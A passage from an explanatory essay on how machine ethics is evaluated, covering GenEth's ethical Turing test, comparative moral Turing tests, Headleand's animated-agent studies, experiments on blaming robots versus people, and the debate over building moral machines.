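Anderson and Anderson used ethicists' judgments as their standard. In what they call an Ethical Turing Test, they gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions and compared the ethicists' answers with those that followed from the principles GenEth had learned. The questions covered medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

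The five ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88%. The project's own ethicist agreed with it on all 28 questions, and the other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21. Without the project's ethicist, the total is 95 out of 112, or 85%. All five agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment, a decision the Andersons think people are unlikely to leave to a machine.

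A GenEth dilemma has two possible actions, so choosing at random would match an ethicist about half the time. GenEth matched the ethicists 88% of the time, but that figure combines cases it had learned from, which made up 60% of the questions, with new ones. GenEth's principles fit every training case by design, so agreement on those cases shows only that other ethicists share the judgements used in training. The remaining 40% test whether the principles extend to new cases, such as a driver who is only slightly over the speed limit.

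The Andersons believe they could raise the agreement by rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features. They probably could, but this would make the test easier, because an ethicist who reads a question built around harm and autonomy is less likely to think of a consideration that the program has no score for. The program also received each case as a set of scores, so the test doesn't show whether a robot could work out those scores at a bedside.

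### The comparative moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a machine succeeds if people who exchange written messages with it cannot reliably tell it from a person. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a version limited to conversations about morality, which avoids the need to settle which ethical theory is correct. But as Headleand points out, most robots cannot hold a conversation, so a robot such as the e-puck would fail regardless of how it had acted. One solution is to give the judge written descriptions of what a person and a machine did, with every clue to their identity removed.

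Judges could still identify a machine because it behaves better than people do. In the comparative moral Turing test, they therefore read about a machine and a person and say which acted less morally, instead of which is the machine. The machine passes unless judges pick it significantly more often than they pick the person.

This test is weak because it counts comparisons without weighing how serious each one is. Suppose judges compare a care robot with a human carer in 100 situations. The robot is more patient in 90, but in the other 10 it ignores a resident who is choking. It would pass easily, although no care home would keep an employee with that record. The result also depends on which person the robot is compared with, since a mediocre robot would pass against a callous carer.

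Conversation is no longer an obstacle, because language models can hold one. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, a model released in 2023, without knowing which was which. They rated the model's reasoning higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. But they were judging what the model wrote about right and wrong, and the agents in *Look Before You Jump In* showed that this is a poor guide to what a robot would do.

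Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that no moral Turing test is enough for an ethical evaluation. They prefer verification, in which engineers design a system to be transparent and to represent explicitly the norms behind its decisions. The Nao's law-by-law comparison meets that description. Verification is the better standard for a machine that can hurt someone, because a checker can look for cases like the choking resident before the robot encounters them.

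### Headleand's two video studies

Headleand also relied on observers, but he used neither conversation nor comparison with a person. He built new animated characters with simulated emotions. In an example from the thesis, each emotional state has a position on a scale of surprise. Panic is at 1.0 for a confident character and at 0.5 for a nervous one, so the same loud bang makes the confident character go and look while the nervous one runs away.

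His first study tested whether emotion made ethical behaviour easier to recognise or more believable. He recorded groups of egoists, altruists and utilitarians fleeing from a danger, with emotions either on or off, and made three recordings of each of the six combinations. Fifty-one people completed the online survey. They read a short definition of each ethical position, watched one recording of each combination and ranked the three positions from most to least likely. They also rated how believable the behaviour was, from 1 to 5. Someone guessing would have put the right position first a third of the time.

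| Group | Recognised, no emotion | Recognised, emotion | Believability, no emotion | Believability, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 73% | 76% | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Altruist | 67% | 57% | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Utilitarian | 55% | 65% | 2.9 | 3.5 |

Overall, participants recognised 65% of the groups without emotion and 66% of those with it, about twice the rate of guessing, so emotion made no real difference to recognition. But it raised believability ratings by about 17%, and 38 of the 51 participants ranked a video with emotion first out of the six. Some participants described the characters without emotion as robotic and those with emotion as indecisive in a human way.

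The second study added an unmotivated control, a group with both the emotions and the ethical rules switched off, leaving only the basic steering. The 78 participants chose from four labels, so someone guessing at random would have been right a quarter of the time.

| Group | Recognised | Most common mistake | Believability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 62% | Unmotivated (33%) | 3.9 |
| Altruist | 56% | Utilitarian (36%) | 3.1 |
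| Utilitarian | 58% | Altruist (31%) | 3.6 |
| Unmotivated | 62% | Egoist (26%) | 1.9 |

(The thesis misprints the number of top ratings for believability, so these averages come from its totals.) Participants were right 59% of the time, well over twice the rate expected from guessing, which is good evidence that the characters behaved in visibly different ways. But participants had the definitions in front of them, and anyone sure of three videos could work out the fourth by elimination, which made the task easier.

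The control group's low believability rating is hard to interpret because Headleand had removed both emotion and ethics, and his first study had already shown that removing emotion lowers the ratings. A control with emotions but no ethical rules would have shown how much the ethics contributed.

Believability was also a poor measure of ethics. In both studies, participants found the egoists the most believable of the groups with ethical rules and the altruists the least. One participant called the altruists unrealistic because they didn't protect themselves, which is a comment on what people do in an emergency rather than what they should do. Another mistook a group of egoists for utilitarians, reasoning that leaving the injured behind helped everyone else escape. The video fit either description, depending on the motive the viewer assumed.

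Many participants also confused egoism with having no ethical motive. One wrote that the agent "just looks out for itself, which isn't ethical". Headleand attributes this to semantics and personal belief, since his instructions had defined egoism as an ethical position. But it matters for his objection to the test at the hole. If ordinary observers don't accept egoism as ethics, they will not excuse a robot for letting someone fall on the grounds that it was following its own ethical code.

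### What people expect of a robot

Observers may also judge robots and people by different standards. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first direct comparison, from two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read about a person or a robot that could sacrifice one life to save four. They expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the person, and they blamed the robot more for not making it.

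Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, again found in three further studies that people blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, and did the opposite for a human. But according to *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), which summarises the work, only robots with a plainly mechanical appearance drew more blame for doing nothing. Humanoid robots and AI systems without a body drew more blame for acting, as humans did.

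Researchers disagree about why people judge humans and machines differently. Using a dilemma about a lethal military strike, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) suggest in *AI in the Sky* that people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure. A human pilot can point to a chain of command, but observers may not extend that justification to a machine. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomised experiments from which other researchers concluded, more broadly, that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions.

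The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants blamed a robot less when its action caused harm than when it caused none, the opposite of what we would expect if they focused on outcomes. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* contrasts the results of Malle's group with a study by Komatsu and colleagues, in which judgements of wrongness did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a robot, or on whether it acted.

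The experiments most relevant to a rescuing robot require it to act. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight of them, with 3,752 participants. After an accident, a robot could save either one innocent victim or the two people who had caused the accident. Participants judged the robot more favourably when it saved the innocent person, and a web survey of about 19,000 people gave the same result. So people do not simply want robots to save the greatest number. The e-puck with two proxy humans heading for the hole had no information about fault, which many observers would apparently have wanted it to consider.

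Appearance can affect approval as well as blame. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023), participants saw photorealistic pictures of the agents and condemned a utilitarian decision more when a "creepy" robot had made it than when a human or a pleasant-looking robot had.

This seriously complicates evaluating robots by asking observers. If the wheeled e-puck and the humanoid Nao ran the same ethical rule and both stood still while someone came to harm, observers might well blame the e-puck more. That is an extrapolation, because these experiments used described or pictured dilemmas rather than robots moving around a room. Still, a survey of impressions may partly measure reactions to the robot's appearance. Some observers may also object to the machine deciding at all. In six of the nine studies in Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, participants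 disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because machines lack a complete mind.

### The case against building moral machines

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the Delft ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject all the reasons that researchers give for building machines capable of moral reasoning.

One reason given for building machines that can make moral decisions is that they are inevitable, because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a robot can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home needs training but no ethics. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator makes the decision.

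Another reason for building moral robots is to prevent harm. People already make dangerous machines, such as lawn mowers and lift doors, safer with guards, sensors and limits on where they may be used. If safety is the goal, van Wynsberghe and Robbins want researchers to call the results "safe robots", since calling a robot "moral" can lead people to believe that it cares about them. They give a similar answer to the argument that complex robots are too unpredictable to program in advance. A Go program's next move is unpredictable, but it endangers no one because the program only plays Go.

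They also doubt that a robot could prevent its own misuse. They imagine a woman who has been drinking and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car will not start because it detects alcohol on her breath. The hope that machines will reason better than people assumes a known standard of moral truth to judge them by, and people might lose their own moral skills if they leave decisions to machines. They also reject the argument that building such machines will teach us about human morality, because people do not reason by ethical theories, and emotion, circumstances and evolutionary history all influence their judgement. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

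Several machine ethicists responded in the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, from different positions. Fossa thinks the Corti example misses the point, because Corti only supports a human decision rather than taking over the task. The Andersons think a robot should do more than avoid harm. They point out that a robot looking after a young child might be right to push him over, hurting him a little, to stop him running in front of a car. They add that there are too few human carers, so the alternative to a robot may be no help at all.

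Poulsen describes a wheelchair that shows how safety and ethics could fit together. It lets an impatient user take the controls, out of respect for the user's independence, but takes them back if a collision is close. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas concedes more to the critics. He thinks designers can build the ethics of present-day care robots into fixed rules that link facts to actions, like those in a cash machine. He expects machines to need explicit moral reasoning only once they can learn about any subject and move about freely.

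The critics' argument is strong for the hole in the floor, where a fence would protect people better than a robot that has to predict where they are walking. It is weaker for the resident who refuses her medicine, because no guard or sensor can settle how much her wishes should count against the harm. A designer can leave that decision to a nurse every time, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins would probably prefer, or let the robot decide the easy cases. If the robot decides any of them, it is weighing one value against another and has to get more than safety right.

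Winfield agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. In 2019 he considered their proposed moratorium premature, since the only such agents were a few laboratory prototypes and commercial development had not begun. If such agents ever became practical, he would want a public consultation first and then stricter oversight than for ordinary robots.

In 2015 he wrote on Robohub that his robot was "not very" ethical. He counts it as an explicit ethical agent, but he also called it an "ethical zombie" because its fixed rules compel it to minimise harm and it cannot justify its decisions afterwards.

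A reporter for the electronics magazine Elektor asked Winfield whether a robot that makes no moral judgements can count as ethical. He replied that being programmed to behave ethically does not make a robot's behaviour unethical. He said that adults can choose whether to behave ethically and are responsible for the choice, whereas his robots are "hard-wired to behave in the way they do".
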